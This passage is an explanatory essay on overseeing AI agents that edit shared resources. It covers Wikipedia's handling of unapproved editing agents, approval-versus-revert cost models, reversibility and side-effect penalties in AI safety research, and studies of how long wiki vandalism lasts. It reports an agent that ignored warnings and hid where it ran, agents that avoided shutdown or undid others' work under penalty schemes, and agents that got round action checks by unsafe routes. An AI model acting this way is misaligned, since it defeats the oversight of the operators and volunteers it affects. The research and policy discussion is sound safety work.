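The case also shows a weakness in Wikipedia's system. Any bot that edits articles needs approval, however slowly it works, so TomWikiAssist broke the rule with its first article. But editors usually notice an unapproved bot because it edits too fast or too much, and this one kept to a human pace and volume, so the existing safeguards could not catch it. Volunteers found it while checking new articles, and they might have missed an agent that only reworded sentences in old ones.

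Lebleu thought editors had been "very fortunate that the bot operated openly". On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid where it was running. It stopped editing, and they blocked it.

Wikipedia's software allows unapproved accounts to save edits, so the approval rule works only if operators choose to follow it. Volunteers have to find the operators who don't after they have acted. Enforcing approval on an open wiki therefore depends on later detection, as act-then-revert does. A company can enforce approval in advance on its own database by refusing to give an agent a password until someone has approved the task.

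### The March 2026 rule on model-written text

When TomWikiAssist was editing, English Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch". Willison (2025) recorded its adoption on 24 November 2025. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a much broader one, which prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, a news round-up in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, set out its two exceptions:

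- Editors may have a model suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after human review, provided that the model adds no content.
- Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow separate guidance on translation.

Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the 404 Media report that broke the news, gave the vote as 40 to 2, while some other accounts give 44 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, wrote of "more than 40 editors", which fits either count. The 40 to 2 figure has the clearer source, but the difference does not affect the outcome, because Wikipedia's editors settle such discussions by consensus and this one was overwhelming.

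Lebleu, who opened the final discussion, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than even a person using a language model could. But discussion of the new guideline had begun in December, before TomWikiAssist appeared, and much of it was about people pasting in chatbot text with invented sources.

The guideline goes further than requiring approval first, because it rules out a whole kind of work without anyone examining a particular agent. Approved bots have to follow Wikipedia's guidelines, so the Bot Approvals Group could hardly approve an agent that writes article text, however well it did in a trial. An agent that repairs broken links could presumably still apply. Where the guideline allows a model's copyedits, a person must approve each suggestion.

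Enforcement again comes after the edit. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that some people write like a language model, so style alone doesn't justify sanctions. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reported in August that editors had since extended the rules for quick deletion to cover "unambiguously LLM-generated pages".

Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source programmers, bans agent software that could "wander", meaning go beyond where its operator intended. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that participants reaffirmed the ban, citing agents that had already caused trouble for their own administrators. The ban covers any agent that could wander, even one that has behaved well.

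The developers of LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs, have debated an approach closer to Wikipedia's. In the thread *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, one contributor pointed out that the project had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even simple scripted text replacements, and allowed them only with the community's prior approval. The contributor put AI-generated changes in "precisely the same bucket".

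In *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, LLVM's developers also approved a proposal for a bot to do a particular task, repairing the project's files for Bazel, a program that builds software from its source code. One participant noted that the plan automated both writing the repairs and submitting them, and asked why it left out the option of having a person submit them. That option would keep most of the saving in labour, and a named person would look at each change before it reached the reviewers.

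### What waiting is worth

Wikipedia's reasons for approval would apply even if editors could undo everything. Economists have a separate argument for waiting before taking actions that nobody can undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached a similar result independently. If an act is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has value because it preserves the chance to use that information. Someone who compares only the average costs and benefits of acting now will act too readily, even by the standards of someone who is indifferent to risk.

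Suppose an agent that manages a shared research database proposes to delete a set of old records permanently. Deleting them saves $1,000 in storage in each of two quarters. There is a 30% chance that some team will need them in the second quarter, in which case their loss costs $5,000. By the start of that quarter, the person responsible will have heard from every team whether it needs the records.

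| Choice | Nobody needs the records (70%) | A team needs them (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +$2,000 | −$3,000 | +$500 |
| Wait a quarter, then decide | +$1,000 | $0 | +$700 |
| Keep them for good | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Deleting now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth $200 more, despite a quarter's wasted storage, because the records survive in the cases where someone needs them. If the chance of a team needing them is *p*, deleting now is worth 2,000 − 5,000*p* dollars and waiting is worth 1,000 − 1,000*p*, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above 25%. An agent that checked only whether deletion had a positive expected value would delete the records whenever *p* was below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, it would delete records that it should have kept for another quarter.

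The result reverses if someone can undo the deletion cheaply. Suppose the agent keeps a backup at negligible cost and restoring the records costs $200. Deleting now saves $1,000 in the first quarter. In the second, it saves another $1,000 if nobody needs the records and costs $200 if someone does. The expected value is $1,640, far more than that of waiting.

Waiting is worthwhile only if it also produces information. If the records' owner will know no more next quarter than today, deleting them now, for an expected $500, is the best choice, and a delay only wastes storage. An approval step likewise only adds delay if the approver clicks "yes" without asking the teams. If the approver does ask but discovers only half of the cases in which a team needs the records, the other half, 15% of all cases, end in a deletion that saves $1,000 and costs $5,000. The expected value of waiting then drops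 from $700 to $100, and deleting the records immediately is the better choice even though they can't be recovered.

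## The case for deciding by reversibility and expected cost

With the research database, the right choice depended on whether the agent had kept a backup. The third position generalizes this into a rule that agents may take actions that are easy to undo without asking, but need approval before taking any others.

Anthropic already advises developers to build agents this way. *Prompting best practices*, its guide to using Claude models, includes a sample instruction that encourages the agent to take "local, reversible actions" such as editing files or running tests. The agent should ask its user before doing anything that is hard to reverse, destructive, or likely to affect shared systems, such as deleting a database table, overwriting a repository's published history, or sending a message. Anthropic wrote the instruction for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that might otherwise do such things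 without asking, and advises developers to test it before using it with other models.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* tells developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether the tool can change anything, whether the change is reversible, and how much money is involved. Software can then pause the agent or call in a person before a high-risk tool runs. OpenAI wants people to oversee irreversible and high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders or authorising large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

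Because developers set OpenAI's ratings in advance, software can enforce them, but each rating covers every use of a tool. A tool that updates customer records has the same rating whether the agent fixes a typo in one address or blanks every customer's address. Anthropic's instruction leaves the decision to the model, which can tell these two edits apart but can also misjudge them. For payments, Anthropic's suggested wording instead tells Claude to prepare a payment but never send it, even if a person has already approved it. Since this wording "doesn't enforce anything", Anthropic also tells developers to have a person approve each use of any tool that can move money.

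Anthropic's sample instruction is awkward to apply to a wiki, because an edit to a Wikipedia article is easy to reverse but also affects a shared system. Taken literally, the instruction requires the agent to ask before every edit. The agent would also be asking its own user, not the readers and volunteers a mistake would affect. Tom, for example, would have asked Bryan Jacobs, who had sent it to edit Wikipedia.

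### How many actions the rule would hold

Very few agent actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the share at 0.8% and gives sending an email to a customer as an example. The company had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a model, from developers who connect their own software to Claude. If the figure is right, a person who had to approve only irreversible actions would see about 8 in every 1,000.

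About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, but this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% is also uncertain. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand, and Claude classified each call without the context of the whole task. For example, copying a file into a folder looks reversible if that context is needed to tell that the folder is public. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make long series of small file edits. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a much higher share of irreversible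 actions.

Even if the 0.8% figure is accurate, it measures only how many actions are irreversible, and their share of the harm could be much larger. Suppose mistakes are equally common in reversible and irreversible actions, but a mistake in an irreversible action does 1,000 times as much harm. Irreversible actions would then account for about 89% of the expected harm. The third position is attractive because approvers could prevent most of the harm by reviewing very few actions.

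Anthropic uses its results to argue against laws or rules requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let the agent run without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, which suggests they are still watching. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the pattern is plausible for programmers who can test the agent's code as it appears. It may not hold on a wiki, where the people watching are usually volunteers, not the agent's user.

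### When approval is worth its cost

Whether approval is worthwhile depends on reversibility, but also on how often the agent is wrong, how soon people notice its mistakes, and how good the reviewers are. A simple comparison of expected costs includes all of these. The costs in the example are in reviewer-minutes, so a cost of 2 is as bad as losing two minutes of a reviewer's time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
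|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an action is bad | 0.05 |
| h | Harm per minute while a bad action stands | 0.1 |
| T | Minutes until someone repairs it | varies |
| r | Cost of the repair | 1 |
| L | Residual harm | 0 |
| q | Share of bad actions that approval catches | 0.8 |
| c | Cost of reviewing one action | 2 |
| d | Cost of delaying one good action | 1 |

A bad action that takes effect does harm until someone repairs it, then costs something to repair, and may leave residual harm. Its total cost is hT + r + L. Under act-then-revert, the expected cost of an action is therefore:

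p(hT + r + L)

Under approve-first, every action needs a review and every good action is delayed. Reviewers miss a share 1 − q of the bad actions, and these cost as much as before. The expected cost of an action is:

c + (1 − p)d + p(1 − q)(hT + r + L)

Approval is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

qp(hT + r + L) > c + (1 − p)d

The left side is the harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the cost of reviewing and waiting. The comparison makes several assumptions:

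- Reviewers never reject a good action, and a bad action they catch costs nothing beyond the review.
- Bad actions that get past review last as long as they would have under act-then-revert. This is doubtful on Wikipedia, where editors watch approved bots less closely.
- People spend the same time looking for bad actions in both cases.
- One action's harm doesn't depend on what other actions the agent takes.
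- It makes sense to add up costs that fall on different people. An operator who counts only their own costs will leave out most of h and r.
- Only the average matters, so a small chance of a disaster is no worse than a steady trickle of minor harm with the same expected cost.

The comparison also leaves out the value of waiting for better information.

With the values in the table, the right side is 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.95, and qp is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Approval is worthwhile only if a bad action costs more than 2.95 / 0.04, or about 74.

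If every repair takes ten minutes, the cost of a bad action is only 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2, so letting the agent act has a much lower expected cost. Suppose instead that nine repairs in ten take ten minutes, but one in ten takes 100 days, or 144,000 minutes. Each action that needs a slow repair then has a cost of 14,401, which raises the average cost of a bad action to about 1,442.

| Time until repair | Average cost of a bad action | Cost per action, act-then-revert | Cost per action, approve-first |
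|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | 2 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 minutes for nine in ten, 100 days for the rest | 1,442 | 72.1 | 17.4 |

The median repair time is ten minutes in both rows, but the better choice differs between them. Approval becomes worthwhile once about one repair in 200 takes 100 days. A study that reports only the median revert time on a wiki therefore doesn't give the wiki's editors enough information to decide whether to require approval, because they also need to know about the slowest repairs.

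They also need to know which pages those are. The example assumes that an error does the same harm per minute on every page, but errors probably last longest on pages that few people read. If h is 0.001 instead of 0.1 for the slow repairs, each costs 145 instead of 14,401. The average cost of a bad action then falls to about 16, and act-then-revert again has the lower expected cost.

The case for approval also depends on the agent's error rate. If 1% of its actions are bad, approval is worthwhile when a bad action costs more than about 374, but if 40% are bad, the threshold is about 8. It is therefore reasonable to review a new agent's work closely at first and less closely once it has a good record, as OpenAI suggests.

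Approving a whole task at once spreads the review and the wait over many edits. Suppose together they are equivalent to 1,000 reviewer-minutes for a task of 10,000 edits, or 0.1 per edit. If 5% of edits are bad and approval prevents only a fifth of those, it is worthwhile when a bad edit does harm equivalent to more than 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.05) = 10 reviewer-minutes. That threshold is far below the 74 needed to justify reviewing each edit, but it is still higher than the harm from a bad edit if someone always repairs it in ten minutes.

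Reversible actions usually have low r and L, and when hT is small too, the situation is low-stakes in Christiano's sense. But T depends on who is watching, not on the action. A wrong dose in a rarely visited article about a medicine is as easy to revert as any other edit, but it may stay there for a year. Some irreversible actions, on the other hand, aren't worth anyone's attention. If an agent adds an unneeded line to a permanent log, nobody can undo it, but the harm is close to zero. Deciding by reversibility alone would let the wrong dose through and hold the log entry for approval.

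### What researchers mean by reversible

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition from automated planning, the study of how programs work out sequences of actions: an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the earlier state. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what the state includes. Every edit to a wiki page is reversible if the state is only the page's text, but hardly any edit is if the state also includes what readers have learned from the page.

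A yes-or-no definition of reversibility is also too crude to guide an agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that breaks a vase because it is in the way with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary, and a ban on irreversible acts would rule out both.

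Krakovna and colleagues were working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent would break eggs to make an omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it would not break a vase to take a shortcut, because the shortcut gains too little.

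One way to measure deviation starts from reachability. If N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, the reachability R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve. The discount γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, states that take longer to reach have lower reachability. If γ is 1, R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

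One possible penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which is at its maximum whenever the agent can't get back. It doesn't distinguish between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach. With s for the current state, b for the baseline and |S| for the number of possible states, it is:

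(1/|S|) × the sum over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a shared folder holds two files, A and B, and deleting a file is permanent. The folder has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, and neither. From the baseline, with both files present, all four are reachable. If the agent deletes A, it can no longer reach "both files" or "only A", so with γ = 1 the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both files, it can no longer reach three of the states, and the penalty is 0.75. The simpler penalty is 1 in either case.

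Now suppose the agent can restore a file from a backup in one step. Every state stays reachable, so without discounting, the penalty for deleting A falls to zero. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.005 because restoring the file takes a step.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it down is quicker but wedges it in a corner for good, while pushing it to the right leaves it movable. Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box even if it moves the box back. Agents with the simpler penalty took the quicker route and wedged the box, while those with relative reachability took the longer route.

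Relative reachability treats all states as equally important. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, ask instead which goals the agent could still achieve. They were concerned about designers who give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Their method, attainable utility preservation, therefore gives the agent a set of additional goals and penalises actions that change its ability to pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i in state s if it took action a now. The penalty is:

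the sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The scale is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, do nothing) over all the goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

An agent considering permanently deleting file A might have three additional goals: writing a report from file A, writing a report from file B, and freeing storage.

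| Goal | Value if the agent does nothing | Value if it deletes A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Report from B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Free storage | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Dividing the penalty of 11 by the scale of 25 gives a scaled penalty of 0.44. Multiplying that by 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used for λ, reduces the agent's reward by about 0.29. If tidying the folder earns a reward of 0.2, the agent scores higher by leaving the file alone.

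The additional goals don't have to include the one the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random and found that as few as five could prevent a side effect. This is encouraging for shared resources, since nobody can list everything that other people use a database for. But the result may not carry over to databases. Most goals in a gridworld depend on being able to move around, so blocking one tends to block many. A handful of random goals for a large database might not involve the one table that another team needs.

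Freeing storage counts against the agent in the table even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to keep agents from avoiding shutdown. If people would switch off an agent that did nothing, hiding from them increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in one of their experiments, but they also warn that penalising gains can interfere with changes people want.

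### When the agent undoes other people's work

Both measures need a baseline. With the obvious one, the state of the world when the agent started, a penalty meant to make the agent careful can give it a reason to undo other people's legitimate edits to a shared resource. Say an agent starts work on a wiki article at 9:00, and an editor adds a good paragraph at 9:20. The article now differs from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by deleting the paragraph. Researchers call this interference.

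Krakovna and colleagues produced interference in a gridworld modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it, an irreversible change. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, measured against the starting state, took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. An agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

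The answer is to compare the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi and the editor would have added the paragraph anyway, so neither change counts against the agent. With this baseline, the agents in the experiment left the sushi on the belt.

The new baseline creates its own problem, called offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for removing vandalism from an article. The vandalism would have stayed without the agent, so the repaired article differs from the baseline and incurs a penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by putting the vandalism back after collecting its reward. In the gridworld version, the agent rescued a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

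Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized once, when it removes the vandalism, and gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this stepwise baseline and saw neither interference nor offsetting in their experiments.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent schedules a page to be deleted at midnight, the page is still there at the next step, and by midnight the deletion would happen even if the agent did nothing more. To catch this, the agent has to project what will happen with and without the scheduled deletion and compare the two.

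Doing nothing isn't always a safe point of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it. Similarly, if an agent is halfway through moving records from one database to another and stopping would leave the data unusable, almost anything it does next looks harmless by comparison.

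These solutions also require the agent to know what would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of a very small world and calculated reachability between every pair of states, which they say is impractical in more complex environments. An agent editing Wikipedia would have to predict what the other editors would have done, and nobody has a perfect model of them.

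Today's agents can interfere with other people's work even when no penalty encourages them to. If an agent's changes break something and it resets the repository to the version it started from, it also discards whatever colleagues have added since. Anthropic's sample instruction requires confirmation for such a reset and prohibits discarding unfamiliar files that may be someone's unfinished work.

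### Later measures and POLAR

The early measures needed a model of the environment or a lot of computation. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues tried to learn reversibility from experience by training a model to put pairs of events in chronological order. If one event always comes before the other, something irreversible probably happened in between. A glass is whole before it is broken, never after, whereas a door can be open before or after it is closed. The agent can then avoid or reject actions that seem hard to reverse.

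This method needs no human labels, but it measures what usually happens rather than what is possible. If editors could easily remove a category from articles but never had reason to, the data would suggest that adding it is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out two other weaknesses. The model looks at a fixed window of time, so it can miss a longer route back, and it applies one threshold to every kind of action, which developers have to retune for each environment. The paper's proposed replacement keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state within a set number of steps, and adds an explicit way to roll back.

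The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) learns to recognise states it can't get out of and uses this to decide when to call for a person. This reduces the time an agent spends stuck, but if it asks only after entering an irreversible state, approval comes too late to prevent the damage.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. They identify three limits of the original method: it requires calculating the best achievable reward for every additional goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their version replaces the additional goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such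 as doing nothing.

The method then adjusts λ after each action according to what happened:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm people will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a fully bad outcome raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions cancel out the extra caution from one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm settles at or below the chosen level if enough caution eventually makes the agent safe. In an experiment with programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target.

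The guarantee covers the long-run average, so it suits recoverable mistakes. A wiki's editors might accept that 5% of an agent's edits are bad, but a company can't accept losing its only customer database just because the agent's next 19 actions were fine. The method also learns only from harm that someone has observed, so if nobody notices the bad edits, the agent becomes less cautious when it should become more cautious.

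POLAR, from October 2026, returns to the planning definition of reversibility. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. The search relies on a table in which a person has entered how each tool's actions can be undone. The examples below are illustrative.

| How the action can be undone | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another action reverses it exactly | Adding a label that the agent can remove | w |
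| Another action reverses it if some condition holds | Changing an order that hasn't shipped | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action makes up for most of it | Booking a ticket that is refundable for a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | Spending a single-use voucher | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | Emailing a customer | 0 |

The number w, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the entry. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, so a sequence that includes an email scores zero, however reversible the other steps are. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If w is 0.9 and the refund fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the ticket scores 0.81 and the agent can book it. If the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.72 and POLAR blocks the booking. Because no language model makes this decision, a developer can see which entry caused it. A missing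 entry can still let a harmful action through, and POLAR doesn't test whether the undo would work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models that scored highest without POLAR did worse with it.

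The results for the retailer were mostly negative, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods most often, because these have effects outside the retailer's database. Customers who ask for a return want those effects. The earlier comparison left out this kind of mistake because it assumed that reviewers never reject a good action.

It is also unclear whether the gain on the airline tasks came from measuring reversibility. In a further test with one model, Kang and colleagues kept only the rule for exact reversals. The airline's table lists no exact reversals, so this version refused almost every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The difference is well within the margin of error, so refusing more often may explain the gain. Task scores also do not measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled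 the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

POLAR's main test was of refusal, whereas the third position would have the agent ask someone. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the customer to confirm, but their records were too incomplete to compare it with the others. Asking might well have avoided most of the losses on returns, since the customer had requested the returns.

Agents may also find a way around a check on individual actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle transactions, in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues consider the evidence for most claims in the field very weak. But a reversibility check could have the same problem. For example,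 an agent that can't delete customer records could overwrite them with blanks, using an editing tool that its developer rated as reversible.

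## How quickly bad edits are found and undone

In the cost comparison, approval became worthwhile once about one repair in 200 took 100 days, even if all the others took ten minutes. Wikipedia has the best evidence on how common such slow repairs are, because researchers have been timing repairs there for more than twenty years. They found that editors undo typical vandalism within a few minutes, but that a small share of damage lasts for months or years. Many of an AI agent's mistakes may last that long too.

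### Minutes in the typical case

*Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) presents a tool that draws an article's history as coloured bands, one colour for each author. Blanked pages appeared as black gaps when an article's versions were spaced evenly, but the gaps vanished when the versions were spaced by date, because other editors had restored the text so quickly.

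To check this impression on a larger scale, they searched Wikipedia's records up to May 2003 for mass deletions. They defined these as versions at least 90% smaller than the page had once been, leaving out redirects to other pages and versions an administrator had saved.

| Kind of version | Number | Median time on the site | Mean time on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 618,502 | 90.4 minutes | 22.3 days |
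| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 days |
| Mass deletions that left an obscenity | 47 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 days |

For mass deletions, the mean time to reversal is almost 4,000 times the median. This is partly because the definition of a mass deletion included well-meant edits that nobody had reason to undo. But even among the 47 obscene deletions, all of which Viégas and colleagues considered unmistakably malicious, the half that took longest to undo lasted about three and a half days on average.

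In June 2009, a Wikipedia editor named Cobb searched the histories of 100 random articles for the most recent clear case of vandalism in each. The results, published in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, covered 25 cases. Editors had repaired 23 of them, with a median time of four minutes, and the other two were still there when Cobb found them. In unpublished studies one and two years earlier, Cobb had found medians of five and six minutes.

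Cobb listed all 23 repair times, which add up to 171,115 minutes. The twelve fastest repairs took 12 minutes combined. The slowest took 152,996 minutes, or 106 days, which is 89% of the total.

Cobb argued that the mean is "completely and utterly useless" for data like these. The slower times roughly fitted a power law, in which the chance that an error lasts longer than time t is proportional to t^−α, and Cobb put α between 0.25 and 0.40. When α is below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite, so the average of any sample mostly reflects how old its oldest case happens to be. An error that has already lasted for some time has a 2^−α chance, or 76% to 84%, of lasting as long again. An error that has survived a month will therefore probably survive another month, and one that has survived a year will probably survive another year.

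That is a good reason not to call the mean the typical time, but the mean is still relevant to harm. No error can be older than the wiki, so the true average is finite, but it depends mostly on the oldest errors and grows as the wiki ages. If Cobb's curve held, the average time an error stood, counting only its first ten years, would be four to six times the average counting only its first year. A sample of 25 is too small to establish the curve, but it does show that some errors can last months even when the median is four minutes.

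Readers of The Signpost pointed out two problems with the sample, which probably bias the results in opposite directions. Cobb sampled articles, not edits, so an article vandalised every day counted the same as one vandalised once in five years. Editors probably watch frequently vandalised articles more closely, in which case the median for all vandalism is below four minutes. Cobb also counted only the most recent case in each article. If someone had inserted a subtle lie a year ago and someone else had added an obscenity yesterday that was removed the same day, only the obscenity would count, and long-lasting vandalism would look rarer than it is.

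### Counting readers instead of minutes

An error on a wiki does most of its harm when people read it. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, therefore estimated how many times people viewed damaged pages. They had detailed traffic logs for only one month in 2007, so they estimated each article's earlier traffic by scaling that month's figures according to Wikipedia's overall growth.

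The researchers counted a version as damaged if someone later restored an earlier one and left a comment that mentioned vandalism or came from an anti-vandalism tool. Three people then judged a sample of reverted versions. The rule was right about 77% of the versions it marked as damaged, but it found only 62% of the damaged versions in the sample, so the true number of damaged versions was roughly a quarter higher than the count.

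Between September 2002 and October 2006, the rule found 2.1 million incidents of damage. Readers saw a damaged page in an estimated 188 million of 51 billion views, or about one view in 270. In the last month the rate was about one in 150. The rate had grown exponentially until mid-2006, when bots that revert vandalism came into wide use. It grew because incidents became more frequent, while editors repaired each one about as fast as before.

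| Views before repair | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| One or fewer | 42% |
| More than 100 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.75% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.06% |

The average incident got about 90 views. The 42% of incidents that editors repaired within one view accounted for less than 0.5% of all views of damaged content, while the 11% that lasted beyond 100 views accounted for at least a quarter.

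The most-viewed incident was the deletion of all the text in the article "Message" in early 2006. The page stayed blank for 35 hours and got about 120,000 views, partly because it was the top Google result for the word. Editors changed the article only about once every 19 days, so perhaps nobody who saw the blank page knew how to restore it. Across Wikipedia, Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it, so a large audience doesn't guarantee a quick repair.

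Many readers may see damage even when editors repair it quickly. In October 2006, more than a tenth of the 3.1 million views of the article "Wiki" showed a damaged page. Editors fixed most of the damage within minutes or hours, but people kept adding more.

To estimate readers' exposure, let v be the number of views a page gets per day and T the number of days a bad edit stands. The expected number of damaged views per bad edit is:

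E[vT] = E[v] × E[T] + Cov(v, T)

The first term is the mean readership multiplied by the mean time to repair. The covariance, Cov(v, T), is negative if errors last longest on pages that few people read, which reduces the total. The median time to repair doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose nine bad edits affect pages with 1,000 views a day, and editors repair each in four minutes. Each gets about three views, for a total of 25. A tenth bad edit stays up for 106 days, like Cobb's slowest case, on a page with three views a day. It gets 318 views, or 93% of the total for all ten edits, even though the other pages get over 300 times as many views a day. Low readership can make slow repairs less harmful, but readership has to be far lower to offset months of extra repair time.

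Views are still only a rough measure of harm, because believing a wrong dose can harm a reader far more than seeing a blanked page. The time of the repair can also mislead, because the first repair may be incomplete. In October 2005, someone replaced the introduction of the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with nonsense. Another editor removed the nonsense the next day but didn't put the introduction back, and five more versions followed before someone restored it in February.

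### The errors nobody caught

Time to revert can be measured only for edits that someone reverted. Suppose an agent makes 100 bad edits, and volunteers revert 60 within a few minutes and never notice the other 40. The median time to revert is a few minutes, and it would be the same if they had missed 400. If volunteers stopped finding the difficult errors, the median would fall, and the wiki would appear to be getting better at correcting errors.

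Priedhorsky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect damage that remained when their records ended. They also left out damage that took more than 15 versions to repair. Kiesel, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Reverted Wikipedia Edits*, also used reverts to identify vandalism. They found it was usually most common on workday mornings outside summer and suspected that people were relieving stress or boredom at work. Their finding covers only vandalism that editors caught, and subtle falsehoods may follow a different pattern.

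Analysts often make the problem worse by counting only edits reverted within a time limit. Automoderator is a program that automatically reverts suspected vandalism on Wikipedia. A test plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, proposes comparing the median time to revert before and after the program is introduced. The baseline counts an edit as vandalism only if it came from an account with fewer than 15 edits that began editing less than 48 hours earlier, and another editor reverted it within 12 hours. The median for these edits therefore cannot exceed 12 hours. The definition is reasonable for testing a tool against crude vandalism, but it would leave out an experienced account whose errors last for weeks.

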